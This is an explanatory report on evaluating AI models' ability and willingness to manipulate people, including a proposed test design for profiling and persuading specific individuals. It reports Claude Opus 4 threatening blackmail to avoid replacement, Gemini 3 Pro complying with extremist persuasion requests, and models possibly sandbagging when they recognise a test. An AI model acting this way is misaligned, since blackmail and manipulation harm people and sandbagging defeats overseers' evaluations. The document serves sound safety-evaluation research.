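Google DeepMind had already used early results from this work to decide whether to release Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that the model manipulated people more effectively than the non-AI baseline but showed no significant improvement over earlier models. The model also stayed below the alert threshold, which is set lower than the real threshold to give advance warning.

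The alert threshold is the more useful of these comparisons because, if a company compared each model only with the one before, small gains could add up to a large one without any single step being significant.

Google DeepMind is still testing for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section of about 15 pages on the subject, which includes testing by independent groups.

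The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has studied the same ability. Its researchers led the large British experiments described earlier. Those experiments also measured average opinion, but they did estimate how much personal information adds.

### Testing whether a model will try

A model's skill at persuasion is separate from its willingness to help a manipulator. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) measured only willingness. They asked recent models to persuade people on harmful subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request without needing to be tricked.

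Google DeepMind had found three months earlier that the same model was below the company's manipulation threshold. The two results are consistent because the threshold concerns how well a model manipulates people, not whether it agrees to. But someone who read only the safety report would not have known how readily the model would try to manipulate people.

A model's refusals on extreme topics are also weak evidence of how it will handle requests to profile officials. It can reasonably refuse every request to recruit for a terrorist group, but not every request to help persuade a minister, because charities, companies and other governments legitimately try to persuade ministers every day, and much of their preparation looks the same as a manipulator's.

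Some tests of willingness to manipulate replace the person with another model. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for manipulative behaviour in conversations with a simulated user. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the user and judged the results. Tests like this are cheap and easy to repeat, but the simulated user may not behave like a person. When Akbulut and colleagues generated artificial conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real people. In the hidden condition of MindGames, by contrast, o3 did much better against people than against a program. A simulated target can therefore make a model look more or less dangerous than it is.

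Anthropic has tested whether a model will put pressure on someone without being asked to. A 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional company. The model read emails suggesting that an engineer was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair.

Of the developers' tests described here, this one comes closest to planning around one identified person. But the model needed almost no insight into him, because the emails contained his secret and the researchers had designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways of avoiding replacement. The test measures the model's willingness to use blackmail, not its ability to work out what would influence a particular engineer. No real person was there to give in to the threat or defy it.

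None of these tests checks a profile of a specific person against the facts or scores a plan based on such a profile. MindGames tests part of the ability to plan from such a profile, but it is an academic game and no developer's threshold depends on it.

### Thresholds or usage rules

OpenAI's approach has some merit. Persuasion is harder to separate from legitimate work than making a nerve agent is, and a single score for it would be hard to interpret because Gemini 3 Pro's results differed between policy, finance and health, and between countries. The user's intent and target also matter a great deal, and a developer can learn about them only by watching how people use the model. The accounts that Anthropic and OpenAI have banned revealed more about the profiling of real officials than any experiment has.

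The decision still drew criticism. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi called dropping persuasion entirely the one big change he was "definitely not okay with". He had thought its inclusion was one of the best things about the first version, and noted that other labs' frameworks lacked it. When discussing AI systems that copy themselves, he argues that it is hopeless to defend only against attacks one can describe in detail. The same argument applies to persuasion, since a model might persuade people in ways its developer hadn't thought to forbid. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, was more neutral, telling Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or folding it into its existing rules.

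I think the critics are right that rules and monitoring can't replace measurement. A rule against manipulation doesn't show the company how much damage a user could do by breaking it, and monitoring reveals the damage only afterwards. Neither works for OpenAI models that people can download and run themselves, such as gpt-oss-20b. Testing those models before release is the only chance to find a problem in time.

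Google DeepMind's framework allows it to count a release as low-risk if other companies' public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This makes sense for any one release, because holding back a model does little good if users can get the same help elsewhere. But it weakens thresholds, because if every company reasons this way, all of them can pass the threshold without adding safeguards.

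Both companies also assume that manipulation does its harm slowly enough for society to respond. That is reasonable for propaganda, which journalists and opponents can see and answer. But outsiders may not know about a private approach to one official, who may sign an agreement the same week.

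## How to test profiling and persuasion planning against a specific person

Developers' published tests measure how far a model shifts ordinary people's opinions on average. To find out whether a model can influence one particular person, an evaluator would have to follow the whole job, from writing the profile to seeing what the person does, and score four stages separately:

1. **Describe.** The model reads a person's speeches, interviews or writing and rates their traits, beliefs and priorities. The evaluator compares these ratings with questionnaires and with the judgments of people who know the person.
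2. **Predict.** The model gives a probability for each answer or choice before the person makes it.
3. **Choose.** The evaluator supplies a fixed set of persuasion plans that differ in argument, messenger or timing. The model picks the one it expects to work best on this person.
4. **Effect.** Someone who has agreed to take part receives one of the plans, and the evaluator measures what they then believe and do.

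Supplying the plans makes the third stage easier to score. It also means that the test doesn't produce new ways of manipulating people.

### Why one overall score would mislead

A model could have a respectable average across the four stages even though its profile contributed nothing to the persuasion. For example, it might describe people well because it has read their biographies, predict their choices no better than a forecaster who knows only their jobs, pick plans at random, and still change many minds because its messages are full of facts.

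Scoring each stage separately shows where a model fails, and giving it the correct input for a stage can show why. In one condition of a test by Di Cursi and colleagues, models answered personality questionnaires using a user's true Big Five scores and no posts. GPT-4's answers matched the true scores best, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. Since GPT-4 could play a character whose traits it knew, its poor results with Facebook posts came at least partly from misreading the person.

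An evaluator could do the same at the later stages by giving the model a profile based on questionnaires before it predicts, or the person's real answers before it chooses a plan. If it still chooses badly with the real answers, a better profile won't help.

### Whose profile to test

| Subjects | What the evaluator can check against | Main weakness | Risk to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting executives or former officials | Long questionnaires, colleagues' ratings, new choices, response to a plan | Few will volunteer, and those who do may be unusually open | Moderate, since a leaked profile could embarrass them |
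| Historical figures whose archives opened later | Private letters, diaries and minutes | The model may know what happened, and nobody can test a plan on them | Low if they died long ago |
| Private survey panels | Unpublished answers from many people | Most members have never held office | Low if the answers stay private |
| Fictional targets | Facts and preferences that the evaluator wrote | They may not behave like people | None |

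No group suits all four stages. Private panels are best for description and prediction because they are large and their answers can't have leaked into the training data. Of the existing panels, the finance chiefs that Graham and colleagues studied are the most similar to powerful decision-makers. A private panel loses some of its value once researchers publish its data. Peng and colleagues put their full dataset online, which lets others check their work, but later models may have trained on the answers.

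Historical figures are useful test targets only if their papers became public after the model's training ended. Otherwise, the training data may include the diary that the model is supposed to predict. Fictional targets, such as the program in MindGames, are an easy way to find faults in the test before real people take part.

Only consenting people are suitable subjects for measuring a plan's effect. In *Who are you?*, a small study with such subjects, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that imitated one of the paper's authors using ten years of personal messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with two partners at once and guessed which was the author. In some rounds, a friend of the author did the impersonating, so the chatbot could be compared with a human impersonator.

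The judges picked the real author over the chatbot in 13 of 20 rounds, and the chatbot over a human impersonator in 7 of 10. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The 95% confidence interval for how often judges picked the author over the chatbot is 43% to 82%, so the chatbot may have been nearly indistinguishable from the author or fairly easy to spot. The study also covers only one target, and writing like someone is a different skill from predicting what they will decide. But a human impersonator is worth including in similar tests, because it shows what an acquaintance could do without AI.

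### Why living officials should not be the targets

A successful test on a serving minister would produce a usable psychological profile of that minister, along with evidence of which approach persuades him. Someone could leak or steal the profile, and the minister couldn't change his personality to make it useless.

Measuring a plan's effect would be worse, because it would mean trying to change a public decision. A minister can consent to a risk only for himself, not for everyone the decision affects, and explaining the experiment to him afterwards wouldn't undo a vote. The evidence would also be poor. Few serving officials will fill in a long questionnaire candidly, so the evaluator would end up checking the profile against the minister's reputation.

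Forecasting the published votes of a court or central bank is less risky, because lawyers and investors already do it and it doesn't involve contacting the judges or central bankers. The evaluator should still only forecast the votes, not plan how to influence them, and should publish only overall accuracy.

Because the tests leave out serving officials, nobody will know exactly how well the results apply to them. Including former ministers partly solves this problem. They have had years of practice at dealing with lobbyists, though they no longer have a private office screening their letters.

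### Controls

| Control | What the forecaster gets | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | Only the question | Whether a typical answer would do as well |
| Office and situation | Job, party, interests at stake and recent events | Whether the profile adds anything to knowledge of the role |
| Another person's profile | The profile of someone similar in the same kind of job | How much of the gain is specific to the person |
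| Anonymised text | The right person's words without names | How far the model relies on reputation |
| Human analysts, with and without the model | The same archive, search tools and time limit | Uplift, or how much the model adds to existing tools |

Suppose a model correctly predicts 61% of people's choices with no profile, 63% with the wrong person's profile and 66% with the right one. The right profile improves accuracy by five percentage points over no profile, but only three of those points are specific to the person. The other two are stereotype accuracy, because the wrong person's profile also produces them. This may happen because any official's profile makes the model's answers more cautious, and most officials are cautious.

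The result depends heavily on whose profile the evaluator swaps in. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a model to sort news articles into categories, using each user's earlier articles as a guide. They then replaced those earlier articles with other people's.

| Replacement for the user's own articles | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| A random user's articles | 10.1 |
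| A similar user's articles | 3.6 |
| A mixture of other users' articles, matched on subject and content | 0.9 |

Most of the ten-point loss came from the change of subject. For users the model had not seen in training, the loss with a similar user's articles was 0.65 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.2. An evaluator testing a former finance minister's profile should therefore swap in another finance minister from a similar party, because swapping in a general would make almost any profile look good. The evaluator should also test people whose data was not used to develop the method.

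A wrong profile can also lower the model's score. With a random user's articles, the model scored 7.9 points below a version trained without any user history, while the user's own articles improved on that version by only 2.3 points. Most of the ten-point loss therefore came from misleading information. A sensible rule is to report either the gain over no profile or the gain over the wrong profile, whichever is smaller. In the invented example, the smaller gain is still three points.

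Good matches may be hard to find. *Less Is Personal* (2026) rejected any record that couldn't be matched with three comparable records from other users. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results apply only to people who have close counterparts, and a head of government with an unusual career might have none.

The evaluator should also vary the profile separately from other material in the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a 13-condition design in which the model gets a matching identity, a mismatched one or none, with or without a long earlier conversation. A similar design could show whether a two-page profile still helps when the model also has 50 speeches.

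To measure uplift, each analyst should profile some subjects with the model and others without it, in random order. The evaluator should also score the model working alone, because the analyst may add nothing or overrule the model's correct predictions.

### Scoring the forecasts

The percentage of correct predictions ignores how confident the model was. The Brier score, on which lower is better, takes confidence into account. Suppose a model is right about 66% of yes-or-no choices and always gives its preferred answer a probability of 66%. Its score is

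0.66 × (1 − 0.66)² + 0.34 × (0 − 0.66)² = 0.224

If the same model gave every prediction 90% confidence, it would score 0.282. Answering "50%" every time would score 0.25, so an overconfident model can do worse than a forecaster who knows nothing, even though it is right two-thirds of the time. This matters because a negotiator may risk more on a prediction that sounds certain.

The evaluator should also calculate the score for every control. If predictions from the wrong person's profile were 63% correct, with equally well-judged confidence, they would score 0.233. The right profile's advantage would then be only 0.009, and detecting a difference that small would require a large sample.

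### How many people a test needs

For the description stage, the number of people needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power at the 5% level is roughly

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh(r))² + 3

By this calculation, showing that a correlation of .30 isn't zero takes about 85 people. A correlation of .20, the average for Peng and colleagues' digital twins, takes 194, and one of .10 takes 783. Showing that a correlation of .30 with the right profile is higher than one of .20 with the wrong profile would take far more, about 1,380 people in each of two separate groups. Testing both profiles on the same people usually takes fewer.

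Asking each person more questions doesn't make up for testing too few people. If a model understands someone well, it will tend to get many of that person's answers right, so the results are not independent. With m questions per person and a correlation of ρ between results for the same person, N answers are worth about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is .10, 1,000 answers are worth about 526 independent ones when they come from 100 people, but only about 92 when they come from ten. A thousand answers from one former minister would show how predictable that minister is, but very little about anyone else.

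Researchers can account for repeated answers from the same person or company in the analysis. Graham and colleagues had 6,075 answers from 1,218 companies, and they adjusted their margins of error for repeated answers from the same company and quarter. Romanova and colleagues calculated their margins of error by repeatedly resampling training runs and users, keeping each user's data together. Running the model again on the same people is no substitute for testing more people. When Graham and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 for each forecast three times, about 96% of the variation was between survey answers and only 4% was between repeated runs.

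The three-point gain in the invented example would be hard to confirm. If the model is right with one profile and wrong with the other on 15% of questions, detecting the gain takes about 1,300 independent questions. A trial with 20 executives and ten questions each would have only 200, so it would probably miss the gain.

### Three ways to grade a plan

Asking experts which plan would work is the easiest test, but their predictions may be unreliable. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues measured the effects of 172 real campaign messages about 21 issues on 23,167 people, then asked 1,524 political professionals and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects. Both groups did barely better than chance. Experience and knowledge of the issue didn't help the professionals, according to Yale University's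 *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

Those messages were for the general public. A chief of staff who has worked with a minister for ten years might judge plans for that minister better, but an evaluator would need to show this before relying on the chief of staff's judgment. Experts are more useful for checking whether a plan's claims are true and whether the messenger could get a meeting. Language models are not an obvious replacement for human judges, because earlier research cited in *LLM Wardens* (2026) found that the models' judgments of persuasiveness differ significantly from people's.

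Many researchers instead have a language model play the target. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) uses such personalised simulations to evaluate persuasion. But a plan can score well because it suits the simulator rather than the real person.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) measured this with records from a Chinese matchmaking service, whose AI sales agent tried to sell parents help finding partners for their adult children. Chen cut off the recorded conversations at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message. Another model then labeled the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying.

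After a sales pitch, 45% of the real parents' messages showed them considering the purchase, compared with 75% of the simulated parents' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were about 4% and 5%. Anyone who used these simulated parents to choose a sales plan would therefore overestimate how well pitching works. Parents who never paid often wrote something like "busy", while their simulated versions asked about the price.

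Chen also tried telling the simulator that it could be bored, impatient or uninterested. This corrected the average but made the parents who eventually paid seem too resistant. The simulator was more likely to refuse, but no better at identifying who would. Replacing Claude with a DeepSeek model gave almost the same bias, so switching to another company's model isn't a reliable fix. The study covers only one service, and its measure of interest depends on a model's labels, but the simulator's replies were wrong in the cases that matter most for a persuasion test.

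Changing the simulator can even reverse a ranking of persuaders. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared five leading models with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that a claim was true or false. The naive persuader ranked first of six with one ordinary simulator of a target and second with another. It ranked last with a simulator that recorded linked beliefs and updated them by fixed rules.

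The last result is easier to believe, but the human participants talked only to GPT-5, so the study didn't measure how people would react to the repetition. Compared with real people's changes in belief, the more elaborate simulator had an average error of .143, and the ordinary ones had .145. A simulator that can reject an obviously bad plan may still be little help in choosing between two plausible ones.

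### Measuring real responses

The most trustworthy test is how people actually respond. An evaluator can't try every plan on the same person, because the first attempt may change how they respond to the next. Instead, the evaluator can randomly assign participants to three groups. People in the first group get the plan the model chose from their own profile, those in the second get the plan it chose for somebody similar, and those in the third get the plan that works best on average. The third group should be included because a mismatched plan may do worse than a generic one.

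The outcome should include a real choice with small stakes, such as how to divide a donation between two charities. Measuring it again a month later would show whether the effect lasts.

This stage needs the most people. If changes in opinion on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a five-point advantage takes about 250 people per group. Detecting an advantage of 0.43 points, the average gain from personalisation in the large British experiments, takes about 34,000 per group. With 20 former officials in each of two groups, the test could reliably detect only an advantage of about 18 points or more. If a test that small found no advantage, a developer could not take that as evidence that the model is safe.

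### Why a test may underestimate a model

A refusal doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. Suppose a model refuses 30% of yes-or-no questions and answers 66% of the rest correctly. Counting refusals as errors gives an accuracy of 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy on the answered questions alone can also mislead, because the model may answer the easy ones and refuse the sensitive ones. The evaluator should therefore report the refusal rate separately and, where the developer allows it, test a version trained without refusals.

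Weak prompting can hide even more of a model's ability. With GPT-5.4 and the same executives, Graham and colleagues' fullest prompt explained about four times as much of the variation in optimism as their poorest. A determined user will try many prompts, so the evaluator should too, but should choose among them on a separate group of people. Picking the best of 50 prompts on the people used for the final score would exaggerate the result.

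A model may also recognise that it is being tested and underperform, or give the answers it predicts the evaluator wants. The evaluator can compare an obvious test with one that looks like ordinary office work, and check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognised either as a test. Similar scores are some reassurance, though the model may have recognised both. Published test questions can instead inflate scores if they appeared in the model's training data.

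### Consent and privacy law

Participants should know that a model will infer things about them that they haven't disclosed, and that someone may try to change their mind. The evaluator can keep the topic secret until afterwards, as long as participants can stop at any time and learn the full purpose at the end. Participants in Moore, Goodman and colleagues' experiment learned only afterwards that they had been talking to a language model. They had been warned that the content might be contentious, and the researchers' university ethics board had approved the study.

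Chen's data came from ordinary customers of the matchmaking service, which authorised the research. The customers knew they were talking to an AI, and Chen removed identifying details. These safeguards may be acceptable for studying existing sales conversations, but they would be a poor basis for an experiment that tests new ways to influence people.

A file on one person usually contains information about others too. Wellyanto and colleagues note that when commercial AI assistants began connecting to users' message archives, the strongest public objection to one release was that the people users had exchanged messages with had never agreed to it. A former official's emails would raise the same problem for staff, relatives and foreign diplomats, though published interviews raise it much less.

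The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers automated processing that evaluates someone's personal characteristics or predicts their behaviour. It gives extra protection to information about political opinions, religion and health, all of which a model might infer from a speech. An evaluator needs a legal basis even when using only public material. The regulation doesn't cover the dead, which is another advantage of testing on historical figures.

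Sending a profile to a commercial model also gives another company access to it. An evaluator without a contract that bars training on the data, like Duke University's, could run a downloadable model on its own computers, but that model would be somewhat weaker.

### The Goldwater Rule

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for office. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *APA remains committed to supporting Goldwater Rule*. Goldwater later won a defamation suit against the magazine.

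In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association adopted what became known as the Goldwater Rule. A psychiatrist may discuss mental health in general, but may not give a professional opinion on a public figure without having examined that person and received "proper authorization". The rule covers more than diagnoses, since saying that a president has no mental disorder also counts as a professional opinion.

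The rule's scope is less clear. *Interpreting the Goldwater Rule* (Martin-Joy, 2017) shows that some psychiatrists read the rule as a ban on comments to the media, while others think it forbids any assessment without an interview. The association's ethics committee has generally taken the first, narrower view, and has allowed psychiatrists to testify in court from medical records alone. In 2017 the committee said that psychiatrists could also assess public figures for national security officials, but then called publicly available information an "insufficient" basis for such opinions. A profile written only from speeches would be hard to justify under that standard.

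Psychiatric News' *Psychoanalytic Association Clarifies Position on Goldwater Rule Equivalent* points out that the rule binds the association's members and that other professions may set their own standards. The rule doesn't bind a political scientist or an AI company. Some doctors also reject its restrictions. MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026) reports that a group of physicians publicly declared Trump unfit.

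Evaluators should follow the reasoning behind the rule even when the rule doesn't apply to them. An AI-written diagnosis of a named person can harm that person whether or not it is right, and readers can't check it. The evaluation doesn't need diagnoses, because its criteria are traits, answers and choices.

The conclusions of the association's 1976 task force on psychological studies of historical and public figures also help in choosing subjects. The task force saw few ethical problems with studying the dead, but it said that a study of someone who had died recently could hurt relatives and that the author should seek their consent. It thought harm to living subjects was much more likely. Its main worry about confidential government profiles was that somebody would leak them.

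### What to withhold

An evaluator should publish the design, the controls, the number of participants, the refusal rates and the average score for each stage. It should withhold individual profiles, the plans that worked best on particular people, and the prompts that most improved the model's planning, since a manipulator could reuse those prompts.

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, so another group, such as a government testing institute, should have access to the full records and repeat the analysis. Chen released the code, prompts and summary statistics but not the raw conversations. That level of disclosure suits a warning that simulators are unreliable, but publishing the prompts from a successful persuasion test would be more dangerous.

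Pseudonyms give prominent subjects limited protection. Describing someone as "a former health minister who resigned over a hospital scandal" identifies them to anyone who follows politics. Publishing also carries risks for the authors. *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* warns that people who publish profiles of foreign leaders may face lawsuits, hacking and harassment, and that those leaders' intelligence services will probably study the profiles.

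### What result would justify concern

An accurate description alone is little cause for alarm, since a good biography also provides one. If generic persuasion plans change many people's decisions, the worry is persuasive models in general rather than profiling.

The results would be worrying if a person's own profile worked better than a similar person's for both predicting and persuading them, and if this held for people whose data wasn't used to develop the method. They would be more worrying if ordinary analysts did better with the model than without it, because many more people could then do this work.

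Before seeing the results, the evaluator should decide how large an advantage matters. One reasonable threshold would be five more people in every 100 changing their real choices when plans are chosen using their own profiles rather than similar people's. Five is somewhat arbitrary, but a change of that size could decide a close vote. Detecting an increase from 30% to 35% takes about 1,370 people per group, which is feasible with members of the public but not with former ministers.

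### Many mediocre profiles

A threshold based on the effect per person can miss the danger of small effects on many people. Suppose one excellent profile raises the chance of changing a president's decision by ten percentage points, which adds 0.1 changed decisions on average. If mediocre profiles of 2,000 officials each raise the chance by half a point, they add ten. Most of those decisions will matter less than the president's, but they could include decisions about planning permits, police investigations and committee votes.

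Inaccurate profiles are also more useful for choosing whom to approach than for understanding any one person. Suppose a model rates 1,000 officials on their openness to a proposal, and its ratings correlate at only .30 with their true openness. Nearly half of the 50 officials it rates highest would be among the most open quarter of the group, compared with 25% of officials picked at random. The ratings would be a poor guide to any particular official, but they would help a lobbyist with time for only 50 meetings choose whom to meet.

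This is practical because language models are cheap to run. Graham and colleagues' main study needed 18,225 forecasts, which would have taken human analysts an enormous amount of work. The Chinese religious-affairs office whose accounts Anthropic banned was already producing thousands of investigations a month.

Working at this scale has limits. Officials talk to one another, and 2,000 approaches are much more likely to attract attention than one. A clumsy appeal based on a wrong guess can also turn a neutral official into an opponent. Some decisions, such as whether to start a war, depend so heavily on one person that a single excellent profile could matter more than thousands of mediocre ones. An evaluation should therefore report the cost and time per profile alongside accuracy, and count the harm from bad approaches as well as the gains from good ones.
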